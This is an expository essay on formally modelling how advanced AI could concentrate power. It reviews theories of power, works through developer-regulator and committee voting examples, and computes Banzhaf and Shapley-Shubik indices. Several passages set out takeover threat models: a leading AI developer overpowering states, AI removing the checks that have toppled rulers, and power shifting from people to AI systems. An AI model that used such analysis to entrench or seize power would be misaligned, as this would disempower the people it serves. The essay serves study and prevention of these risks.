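# Modelling the concentration of power through advanced AI: formal methods and theories of power

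## What a model of AI-enabled power concentration has to represent

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let a few developers, firms, governments or individuals gain far more power than anyone holds today. To make that possibility precise enough to reason about, a formal model specifies who the actors are, what each of them can do, what follows when they do it, and how AI would change the answers. The subject is new, but most of the tools come from older work on power, voting and monopoly in political theory, game theory and economics. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that only a few dozen people work on the AI version of the problem. It also describes the starting point, in which almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live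 in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

### A developer and its regulator

Suppose one company has the best AI system in the world by a clear margin, and a state regulates that company. Is the company more powerful than the state?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks an AI company could become powerful enough to do so. If one developer pulled far ahead, police and armed forces might have no adequate defence against AI-enabled attacks except that developer's own AI. The developer might also keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons that threaten the US military. A reader commenting as Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or wholly nationalise the AI companies and decide what their systems aim at. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, by Sharma and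 Monalisa, describes a less dramatic change that they think is already happening, in which public authority increasingly works through systems that private companies built, without those companies replacing the state.

It is hard to say whether these views conflict, because "more powerful" could mean several things. Suppose the state can fine the company, jail its executives and seize its data centres, but cannot defend its own networks for a week without the company's software. The state is probably more powerful if the test is which can shut the other down, but the company may be if the test is which could change the world more without help. If the test is whose wishes prevail when they disagree, the answer depends on the issue, since a state that gives way on AI licensing may still get everything it wants on tax. No evidence could show whether the company is more powerful than the state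 until someone chooses a test.

### Stead and Hobbs's definition

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs offer a definition that modellers can use. They describe power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including against resistance, a wording adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Under their definition, extreme AI-driven power concentration occurs when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes "structurally entrenched", meaning that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

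A scenario has to pass three tests to count as AI-enabled power concentration. First, AI has to enable an actor to acquire power. This could happen through unequal access to the best software, either gradually, as one laboratory or country extends its lead, or instantly, if somebody hacks or seizes a system. It could also happen through unequal access to hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor might gain power even when everyone has the same AI, if it is better placed to benefit, as a government with a large security apparatus would be.

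The power then has to disempower a majority of people. Stead and Hobbs have in mind coups and the capture of regulators, the loss of wages to automation, automated surveillance and enforcement, and manipulation of the information people rely on to organise against any of these.

Finally, a model has to represent entrenchment, which sets these scenarios apart from most tyrannies and monopolies in history. Dictators have fallen to their generals, strikes, foreign rivals and old age. AI might remove each of these dangers. A leader with loyal AI systems would need fewer generals, people could not strike effectively if nobody needed their labour, rivals could not catch up with a large enough lead, and values fixed in software would outlast the leader. Societies might also come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they could not switch them off.

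The definition attaches no numbers to "severely", "small group" or "meaningfully", so a modeller must decide how to quantify them. A more awkward decision is whether the actor must actually disempower a majority. The definition requires only enough power to do so, while Stead and Hobbs's explanation of it requires that the actor use the power in that way. A ruler who could strip everyone of a say, but governs mildly and consults widely, meets the first condition but not the second. Power may also become concentrated without anyone planning it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, contrasts deliberate power-seeking with emergent dynamics, such as a race in which competing actors deploy extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it. A model in which somebody must choose to disempower the rest will miss such cases.

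### Two reasons AI might concentrate power

Rulers and executives have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers*, the launch essay of an OpenAI blog, that a state depends on the willingness of the soldiers and police who apply its force, the officials who run it and the taxpayers who fund it. If autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres replaced these people, a government could hold on to power without their cooperation. Large private projects have also depended on willing workers. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom had to be persuaded that the work was at least acceptable. Selectorate theory, a political science theory about the supporters a ruler cannot do without, gives this argument a formal version. It is uncertain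 how widely the argument applies. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* observed that Norway grew rich on oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian, and expected the same even if resource income rose to 95% of its GDP. But Norway is only one country, and its oil income has never come close to that share.

A capability lead may also grow over time. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the leading developer may improve fastest. Cotra argues that even if all developers improve along the same path, the same lead in calendar time becomes a much larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. In a hypothetical example, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic,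 wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes the passage and advises readers to ignore what the laboratories say about risk, because their conduct has not matched it. Even if Amodei is right about the speed, it need not lead to a monopoly, because several developers may accelerate together. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that competition between closed developers "erodes the possibility of monopoly", and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, erode it further.

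Either mechanism can operate without the other. Automation could move power from workers and soldiers to the owners of a dozen rival AI systems, with nobody in the lead. One state could also acquire far better military technology than everyone else while its economy still ran on human labour. The difference matters when choosing remedies, because breaking up the leading developer would shrink its lead but would not restore the leverage of soldiers replaced by drones.

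### Resources, power, its exercise and its concentration

Arguments on this subject often confuse four different things. One is a power resource, which is something an actor can use to gain or exercise power, such as money, soldiers or legal authority. Nvidia's 83% market share is a power resource, but we can't infer from it what Nvidia could get a government to do. If a company relies on another firm's factories and on export licences, its market share may be of little use in a dispute with a state. Similarly, 80,000 Hours concedes that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, because the people who run them now will fight to keep them.

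Power is the ability to secure an outcome, and an actor can have it without using it. If a regulator quietly drops a rule for fear of losing a company's software, the company gets its way without acting, and an observer who counts only visible acts will miss its power. People can also act without having power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, sketched a future America in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits wins, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both. The voters in her scenario still cast votes but can no longer change the decisions that matter.

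Concentration is a property of the whole distribution of power, so no fact about a single actor can establish it. For example, when a second developer catches up with the leader, it gains power, but concentration between the two falls. People can also lose power without power becoming more concentrated. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration from a power shift, after which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. People would be just as powerless, but a measure that captured only how unevenly the actors shared power might barely change.

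### What a formal model is, and what it is for

A formal model includes the actors, the options open to each, the rules that turn their choices into outcomes, and the value each actor puts on those outcomes. Its assumptions are precise enough that anyone who accepts them has to accept the result.

The developer and its regulator make a small example, with invented numbers throughout. The state can enforce a licensing rule or drop it. The developer has threatened to cut off the state's access to its AI if the state enforces. Let *v* be the value to the state of enforcing the rule, *c* the damage it suffers if it loses the AI and has no substitute, and *p* the probability that it can replace the system in time, by seizing it or by buying a rival's. Dropping the rule is worth 0 to the state. Enforcing it is worth

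*v* − (1 − *p*)*c*

so the state enforces only if *v* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Set *v* = 10 and *c* = 40. If *p* is 0.9, the expected damage is 4 and the state enforces. If *p* is 0.5, the expected damage is 20 and the state gives way. The switch comes at *p* = 0.75.

The developer's AI is equally good in both cases. Its quality affects *c*, but with *c* held fixed, the outcome depends on whether the state can replace the AI. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and her commenter, Linch, seems to be about this. Cotra imagines a lead so large that no other system is an adequate defence, which puts *p* near zero unless the state can seize the developer's system. Linch expects the government to take control. The example also assumes that the developer isn't bluffing, though it might be if the state's custom is worth more to it than escaping the rule. It further assumes that the state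 knows *p* and acts as a single agent, but "the state" might be a president, a legislature and an army with different wishes.

An explanation of this kind, which identifies the quantity that makes the difference, is the most modest use of a model. A model can also compare policies. For example, keeping several companies at the same capability level would raise *p*. Cotra points out that a tighter race also leaves developers less slack for safety work, a drawback that the small model above omits. She is more interested in requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. 80,000 Hours notes that strengthening government oversight might make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier. A model that treats the state as a single actor cannot represent that trade-off.

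A model is useful for deciding what to monitor. Based on the reasoning above, a government would learn more from regularly estimating how long it would take to replace its main AI supplier than from following that supplier's test scores.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a model. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, chiefly because the company's own government can notice its growing strength and step in. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the model adds no evidence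 of its own. However, a reader who finds 8% too low can use the model to identify the judgement they dispute, which is probably the government's chance of noticing and acting in time.

### The order of the work

Any larger model has to start by defining power, because the definition determines what counts as measuring it. Power is easiest to measure where decisions follow known rules, as on a company board or in a legislature, because an analyst can count how often an actor's support decides the result. Without such rules, the analyst can instead assess how wide a range of goals an actor could achieve. Both methods give results for particular settings, so the analyst must then establish whether economic, military, political and informational power can be compared at all before summarising the whole distribution of power as a single number for concentration.

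The work described so far models power at a single moment. A model that includes AI also has to represent how rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation would change, and under what conditions a lead would grow until nobody could reverse it. Each addition makes the model more general but harder to check, so modellers have to choose between rigour and generality, and they need to test the model against cases whose outcome is known. Even if the mathematics is sound and the model passes these tests, it remains unclear how much anyone should conclude from it about the future.

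## Choosing a definition of power

Weber originally defined power as the chance, rather than the ability, to realise one's will even against resistance, a definition that Who Rules America's *Studying Power* describes as a favourite among sociologists. To measure this chance, a modeller has to know what an actor wants and estimate how often the actor would get it against resistance. The estimate is partly hypothetical, because the resistance may never come. If nobody has opposed a developer, a modeller can't tell from its record whether it would defeat its first opponent or give in at once.

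Weber's definition also gives no way to distinguish an actor who causes an outcome from one who merely welcomes it. Later definitions make this distinction in different ways and require different evidence. The definition a modeller picks determines which kinds of influence the model can represent.

### Dahl: a difference between two probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and ordering every driver to keep to the right. They would all do so, but nobody would credit him with power over them, since they keep right anyway. A policeman who sends them off their usual route does have power. Dahl's intuition was that A's power over B lies in getting B to do what B would not otherwise do. He measured its amount, *M*, as follows, where *w* is something A might do and *x* is B's response:

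*M* = P(B does *x* | A does *w*) − P(B does *x* | A does not do *w*)

In one of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request doesn't change that. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so *M*, the change in probability, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl's right to fail Jones is a power resource, or what he calls the base of his power. *M* is 1 if B always does as A asks and would never do it otherwise. It is 0 if A's act makes no difference, and negative if B reacts against A, like a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

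Suppose a ministry adopts a rule with probability 0.8 if an AI developer lobbies for it and 0.3 if the developer doesn't (the numbers in this and the other ministry examples are invented). Dahl's measure of the developer's power over the ministry on this rule is the difference between these probabilities, 0.5.

To estimate that from real cases, a modeller needs to know how often ministries adopt such rules with and without lobbying, other things being equal, which is hard to ensure. Suppose lobbying has no effect, but some ministries are receptive and adopt 80% of these rules while the rest adopt 30%. If developers lobby only the receptive ministries, the records will show the same difference of 0.5. Dahl deliberately avoided equating power with cause, but a modeller has to treat power as causal, because a difference in frequencies is evidence of power only if A's act produced it. Dahl did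 require that A act first and that A and B be connected in some way. He described a company whose president secures immediate compliance with every new policy, but an investigator then learns that each policy came from the head of the sales department.

Dahl found influence hard to measure even in the US Senate, which keeps unusually good records. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954 by their influence on foreign policy and on taxation. Nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves instead. A senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would therefore rank highest without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A small AI firm that endorses whatever the market leader endorses would look influential for the same reason.

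*M* is also poorly suited to comparing power across settings. Dahl could almost always get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it impossible to say who had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of behaviour affected, the number of people and the change in probability.

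### What it costs to use power, and to refuse

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that power can't be measured by changes in B's behaviour alone. He added what A gives up by using its power and what B would lose by refusing, and called the latter the strength of A's power. Suppose two developers can each raise the ministry's probability from 0.3 to 0.8, one with a telephone call and the other only by promising to build an expensive data centre. *M* is the same for both, but the first developer gives up so little that it could do this every week.

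The licensing example above already included the cost of refusing, as (1 − *p*)*c*. The state valued enforcement at 10, so it gives way at an expected cost of 20 and would still give way at 12. At 12, however, a much smaller improvement in its position would make it resist. A modeller who records only compliance will miss how close the state is to resisting.

A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations*, extends the approach to groups whose members all have some power over one another, as developers and ministries usually do. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing mathematical rigour to a subject that only sociologists had studied until then, which is unfair to Dahl, and to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, who had published an index of voting power in 1954. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion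 of Power*, left Harsanyi out of a comparison of five formal definitions on the grounds that costs did not alter the basic theory. But including costs requires the modeller to estimate what each side values when both have reasons to exaggerate.

### Issues that never come up

Dahl and his followers studied power by examining decisions. In his study of New Haven, Dahl counted how often each participant's proposals succeeded and ranked people by their share of successes. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that people also exercise power by using the community's values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making.

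Suppose officials draft ten rules that an AI developer dislikes. Seven never reach the minister, because the developer's allies on an advisory board send them back for further study. The minister adopts two of the remaining three. The record of decisions shows one win and two losses for the developer, although the developer escaped eight of the ten rules. To count the blocked rules, a modeller needs a list of the issues that would have come up without the obstruction, and has to infer most of it from leaked drafts, abandoned consultations or comparable places where the issue did arise. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974, second edition 2005), points to Matthew Crenson's book on American cities' neglect of air pollution as an unusually interesting attempt to do this.

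Pluralists replied that no one can verify an event that never happened. Bachrach and Baratz answered that nondecisions are themselves decisions, which an observer can in principle find. *Nondecisions and Power*, a 1975 critique, argues that the term conflates covert control by somebody with a general bias that nobody in particular arranged. A formal model can separate the two by treating the advisory board's move as an option that one player chooses and a legal presumption in favour of new products as a rule of the game. A modeller who attributes both to the developer will overstate its power.

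Under Bachrach and Baratz's narrow definition, A has power over B only if they disagree and B complies for fear of a penalty. They illustrate this with a sentry who shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at an intruder. If the intruder stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun was irrelevant and the sentry exercised no power. If the intruder runs on and the sentry shoots him, the sentry used force rather than power, because the threat failed. If the intruder wanted to die and provoked the sentry on purpose, the intruder had power over the sentry.

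They also draw on political scientist Carl Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass can have a perfect record but little power over Congress. Anticipation can also hide power when B obeys before A acts, as when the regulator above quietly drops a rule. Dahl's measure of A's power may then be 0. It is more useful to compare what the regulator does when the company could retaliate with what it does when the company could not, for instance because the regulator has signed a contract with a second supplier. B can also misjudge A and give up something A never wanted. In that case the regulator would have acted out of fear of the company, but the company would not have secured an outcome it favoured.

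### Lukes and the earlier counterfactual

In all these cases, B would still rather do something else. Lukes thought such accounts overlooked the most effective kind of power, which shapes people's perceptions and preferences so that they accept their place and have no grievances. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) quotes his suggestion that the supreme exercise of power is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have".

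Suppose the developer spends several years training the ministry's officials and paying for the research they read. The ministry now wants the rule for what it sees as its own reasons, and adopts it with probability 0.8 whether or not anyone lobbies. Dahl's measure of the developer's power is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, the same as for a developer the ministry had never heard of, although Lukes would say the developer has more power than before.

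An obvious repair is to start the model earlier, so that shaping is an act in its own right:

| Probability that the ministry adopts the rule | Developer lobbies | Developer does not lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has not shaped the ministry's wants | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Developer has shaped them | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Dahl's *w* can be any act, so his formula can also be applied to shaping. If the developer does not intend to lobby, shaping raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.8, which accounts for the missing 0.5. If the developer would have lobbied anyway, shaping doesn't change the outcome. The developer then gains only what it saves on lobbying, which Harsanyi's costs would reflect but *M* does not.

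The arithmetic now works, but the 0.3 has become much harder to defend. It used to be the probability for a ministry that nobody had lobbied, and there are many such ministries. Now it depends on what these officials would have wanted if the developer had never trained them, and somebody else might have trained them instead. If consumer groups had trained them, the probability might have been 0.1 and the developer's effect 0.7. If a rival developer with the same interests had trained them, the probability might have been 0.8 and the effect 0. Each of these baselines is reasonable for some purpose. The ministry has only one history, so evidence for any of them has to come from other ministries, which differ in other ways too.

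A longer causal chain also cannot distinguish domination from education. The figures would be the same if the developer had taught the officials something true that they were glad to know. Lukes came to think that he had been wrong to define power by its harm to B's interests, since people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others, and domination is only one kind of power. To identify domination, a modeller needs a view of the officials' interests that is independent of what they say they want. Nelson Polsby, one of the pluralists, thought this made the theory impossible to disprove, because an analyst could attribute any disagreement to false consciousness.

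B's preference may rest on a false belief that A spread. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, give the example of American campaigns that presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny share of the assets taxed. In such cases, a researcher can correct the belief and see whether B still holds the preference. This test won't work if A has changed B's values rather than B's beliefs.

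Some critics doubt that power of this kind is common, or even possible. The anthropologist James Scott argued that subordinate people are always resisting, often covertly. If he is right, the trained officials may adopt the rule but fail to enforce it, which a modeller could check by tracking enforcement after adoption. The social theorist Jon Elster denied that power can produce willing compliance with domination at all. By contrast, Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a further face of power, in which AI systems act on forecasts before anyone reaches a decision. Most of their examples, such as software that chooses which cases an investigator sees first, look like faster agenda control, and they offer no measure to distinguish the two.

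### Structural power or luck

An actor with structural power may benefit from its position without having lobbied, threatened or shaped anyone. Lukes and Haglund point out that governments need a healthy economy to be re-elected, so investors constrain politicians just by making ordinary business decisions. The political economist Susan Strange located structural power in the structures of finance, production, security and knowledge, which limit what everyone else can feasibly do. A ministry that collects taxes with one developer's software might drop a rule because it fears the service would suffer, even if the developer knows nothing about the rule.

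The developer performs no act that could go into Dahl's formula, so a modeller has to compare two arrangements, such as a ministry with an alternative supplier and one without. Someone then has to decide whose power, if anyone's, the difference represents. Lukes and his critic Clarissa Hayward argue about this in *Nobody to shoot* (2008). Hayward thinks it is a serious omission for the study of power to leave out structural constraints on freedom that are significant, unequal and possible to remedy.

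The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call much of this luck. As Lukes and Haglund set out the argument, Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. An actor's chance of success is therefore

success = luck + decisiveness

In the original ministry example, the developer's luck is 0.3 and its decisiveness is 0.5, which sum to 0.8. After the developer has trained the officials, its luck is 0.8 and its decisiveness is 0, so the sum is unchanged. It is odd to call this an increase in luck, because the developer's own campaign caused it.

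Barry holds that an actor has more power the wider the range of opposition it could overcome, and he does not equate power with either term. If Mexico's interests usually coincide with those of the United States and Costa Rica's do not, Mexico will do better than Costa Rica, but only because it is luckier. Dowding similarly defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in other people's preferences.

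Two developers might each have a 0.9 chance of getting their way with a friendly ministry. With an indifferent ministry, the first has a 0.8 chance and the second 0.2, and with a hostile one they have 0.7 and 0.1. If the three kinds of ministry are equally likely, the first developer scores 0.8 and the second 0.4, even though their chances are equal under the present friendly government. Capturing this difference is an advantage of the definition, because a firm that prospers under a government that shares its aims may be helpless after the next election. However, the modeller has to decide which preferences are possible and how much weight to give each. The calculation also does not count a developer's success in making the ministry friendly as power.

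The two sides disagree most sharply about what Dowding calls systematic luck. He argues that capitalists often get what they want without doing anything, because of how society is organised, and that if they have only luck, they will be unable to respond to a challenge. He also warns against assuming that wherever people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them. Lukes and Haglund reply that luck which is systematic should hardly be called luck. Countries with a social democratic history, such as the Scandinavian ones, distribute income differently from others, and Lukes and Haglund take this as evidence that past political choices decide how much power capital has.

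Much of this disagreement is about when the model starts. If it starts today, it takes a developer's central place in a state's tax system as given, and Dowding's test shows what the developer could do in a dispute. If it starts ten years earlier, that place is the result of contracts that people sought and signed. A government can use the first model to predict next month's dispute, but it needs the second to avoid becoming dependent again.

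### Power over and power to

Most of these definitions concern "power over", the ability to change what another actor does. Haugaard (2019), in *Rethinking the Four Dimensions of Power*, puts Weber, Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes in this group. Other theorists instead define power as "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes. Stead and Hobbs's definition covers both.

Someone can dominate others and still lack the power to solve a problem directly. Wentworth, in *Three Notions of "Power"*, recalls that in 1774 an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. He could command almost anyone, but nobody he could command knew what Jesty knew. Wentworth guesses that advanced AI would have little use for dominance and would rely on trade and on solving problems directly.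 One commenter thought the opposite, arguing that defence, law and taxation all rest on dominance and that insights like Jesty's will matter less once intelligence is abundant. Who is right depends on how well AI systems could coordinate without an enforcer, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

Riker showed how much the choice of definition affects measured power. Suppose three people have equal chances of deciding an outcome and no influence over one another. Shapley and Shubik's index, which measures power over outcomes, gives each of them one third. Dahl's measure, which concerns one person's power over another, gives zero for every pair. Riker traced the difference to two ideas of cause. Dahl's definition treats a cause as a recipe, something A can do to make B respond, and in some situations no such recipe exists. Shapley and Shubik's definition comes closer to a full account of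 why the outcome occurred, and since some outcome always occurs, there is always power to divide.

An index that divides a total of 1 among the human members of a board cannot show the shift of power from people to AI systems mentioned earlier. The members' shares will still add up to 1 after the board has begun to approve whatever its software recommends. To capture this loss of human power, a modeller has to include the AI systems among the actors or use a measure that can fall to zero for everyone.

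"Power over" suits questions about captured regulators, coups, surveillance and persuasion, where the issue is whether somebody can make others comply. "Power to" suits questions about what a developer or an AI system could accomplish alone, such as designing a weapon or a vaccine. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* combines them by defining an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. It counts shaping social relations as an outcome, so "power over" becomes a special case of "power to". This is convenient mathematically, but the resulting model can treat other people as part of the environment. A developer that can cure a disease gains "power to", and the people it cures may gain it too, so a model of extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense also has to show what a majority of people can no longer do.

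### Does a model need the right definition?

Lukes maintains that power is an essentially contested concept, meaning that people will go on disagreeing about it because their disagreement is partly moral and political. Lukes and Haglund explain this by arguing that one actor has more power overall than another if it controls more significant outcomes, and that deciding which outcomes are significant requires a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that the claim that power is essentially contested is itself disputed. Another view is that "power" is a family-resemblance word, like "game", whose uses overlap without sharing any single feature. There would then be no correct definition, and theorists should judge each usage by whether it helps with the task at hand.

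Modellers can answer both views with a position Dahl took before either became popular. He expected "a variety of theories of limited scope", each with a definition that suited its own research, rather than a single theory of power. Riker asked that every definition at least make clear what kind of cause it assumes. A government that wants to know whether limits on lobbying would change its licensing decisions needs Dahl's *M*, and it can get an answer without settling what power really is.

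Lukes and Haglund object that a narrow definition is never as neutral as it looks, because once an analyst has shown that power in the narrow sense is absent, other people stop asking about other kinds of power. They seem right about how people use such results, but this is no reason to avoid narrow definitions. An *M* of 0 for lobbying shows only that lobbying made no difference, and a modeller who reports it has to say that the developer may still have power over the ministry. Dahl also defended his formal definition as a standard against which researchers could see the defects of whatever measure their data forced them to use. The main candidate definitions differ as follows.

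| Definition | What a modeller must observe or assume | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | What the actor wants, and its chance of getting it against resistance that may never come | Does not separate causing an outcome from welcoming it |
| Dahl | How likely B's response is with and without A's act, other things being equal | Blocked issues, obedience in advance, and wants that A shaped earlier |
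| Harsanyi | The same, plus A's cost of using its power and B's cost of refusing | Cases where A does not act, and costs that either side misstates |
| Bachrach and Baratz on agendas | Which issues would have come up without obstruction | Consent that A has produced by changing what B wants |
| Lukes | What B would otherwise have wanted, and what B's interests are | Hard to tell from education, and easy to assert without evidence |
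| Structural power | How outcomes would differ under another arrangement | Whose power it is, if anyone's |
| Barry and Dowding | The actor's chance of success across a range of other people's preferences | How those preferences came about |
| Power to | Which outcomes an actor could bring about if it chose | Who loses power as a result |

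## Measuring power where decisions follow known rules

In the ministry examples, the hardest number to estimate was the probability that the ministry would have adopted the rule if the developer had behaved differently. When a committee votes under a fixed procedure, nobody needs such an estimate, because anyone who knows the procedure can change one member's vote on paper and see whether the decision changes. Researchers have measured power in councils and shareholder meetings this way since the 1940s. In 2026, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used a related approach to model how human power changes when AI systems take part in collective decisions.

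### Simple games

The standard model of such a committee is a simple game: a set of members and a list of the coalitions that can pass a proposal. Any group of members counts as a coalition, even if they have never communicated. Coalitions on the list are called decisive here, though most of the literature calls them "winning". *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives the usual conditions: a coalition with no members is not decisive, the coalition of all members is, and a decisive coalition stays decisive when others join it. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any one of its members. The minimal coalitions fully describe the game, because every other decisive coalition is one of them with extra members.

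In many bodies, each member has a weight, or number of votes, and a coalition is decisive if its votes reach a quota. A member's number of votes can be a poor guide to its power. In an example from Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues, three members hold 4, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 4 to pass. The first member is a dictator, meaning that it decides everything alone. The other two are null players, meaning that they have no power, even though they hold three of the seven votes.

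Something similar happened in what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, the six countries on its Council of Ministers had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and the main voting rule required 12. Luxembourg had the single vote. Since the other countries all had even numbers of votes, their votes could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg's vote never made a difference. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, add that Luxembourg later gained power three of the times new countries joined, mostly because the negotiators blundered in setting the weights.

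### Three developers and 100 votes

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, sit on a joint body that decides whether to allow unusually large training runs. They hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51. (The numbers in this and the later committee examples are invented.) A and B together have 99 votes and A and C have 51, so both pairs are decisive, as are all three together. B and C have only 50. A can therefore block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one.

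One way to measure power is to count how often each member is critical to a decisive coalition, meaning that the coalition would fail without it. The physician and mathematician Lionel Penrose published a version of this method in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. If *c*ᵢ is the number of decisive coalitions to which member *i* is critical and *n* is the number of members, then

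absolute Banzhaf index of *i* = *c*ᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Banzhaf share of *i* = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

When only A and B vote yes, both are critical, and the same is true of A and C. When all three vote yes, only A is critical, because A and either of the others can still win if the third drops out. The counts are therefore 3 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The absolute indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Each is the probability that a developer's vote decides the outcome if the other two each toss a coin to decide how to vote.

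Penrose derived the same figures from how often each voter is on the winning side. A is on the winning side in 7 of the 8 ways the three could vote, and B in 5. But a null player would be on the winning side half the time by chance, so Penrose doubled the success rate and subtracted 1. For A, this gives 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4.

Shapley and Shubik's index starts from a different count. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, exactly one member is pivotal, which means that the coalition becomes decisive when that member joins. A member's index is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal:

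*φ*ᵢ = Σ *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

The sum runs over every coalition that lacks *i* and becomes decisive when *i* joins, where *s* is the number of members without *i*. Those *s* members can arrive in *s*! orders, and those who come after *i* can arrive in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders.

Three developers can join a coalition in six orders. If A comes first, whoever comes second is pivotal, so B is pivotal in ABC and C in ACB. In the other four orders, A is pivotal, because B and C together fall one vote short. The Shapley–Shubik shares are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

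B is no more powerful than C by either measure, although it has 49 times as many votes. If one vote moved from B to A, A would have 51 votes, decide everything alone and hold all the power on both indices, while B would become a null player with 48 votes. If A instead gave one vote to C, any two developers would have a majority and all three would be equally powerful.

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Banzhaf shares | Shapley–Shubik shares |
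|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | A with B; A with C | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 52 | A with B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Votes are a power resource, and a concentration index computed from them would hardly register any of these changes. The last row shows that power can also shift when nobody's votes change. With a quota of 52, C becomes a null player, and A and B need each other equally.

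Designers of institutions can adjust the quota to bring members' power closer to their share of the votes. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated Banzhaf shares for the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, which usually requires half the votes but 85% for some important decisions. She found that members' shares of power would match their shares of votes most closely at a quota of 58% or 59%. Governments rarely agree to change the weights, so negotiating over the quota may be more practical.

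### When the two indices disagree

The two indices gave A similar figures, but they differ widely in some other bodies. In one of Petróczy's examples, one member holds 20% of the votes, many small members split the rest equally, and a proposal needs half of the votes to pass. With 50 small members, the large member has about 48% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. With 300 small members, its share is 99.9% on the Banzhaf index and still 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

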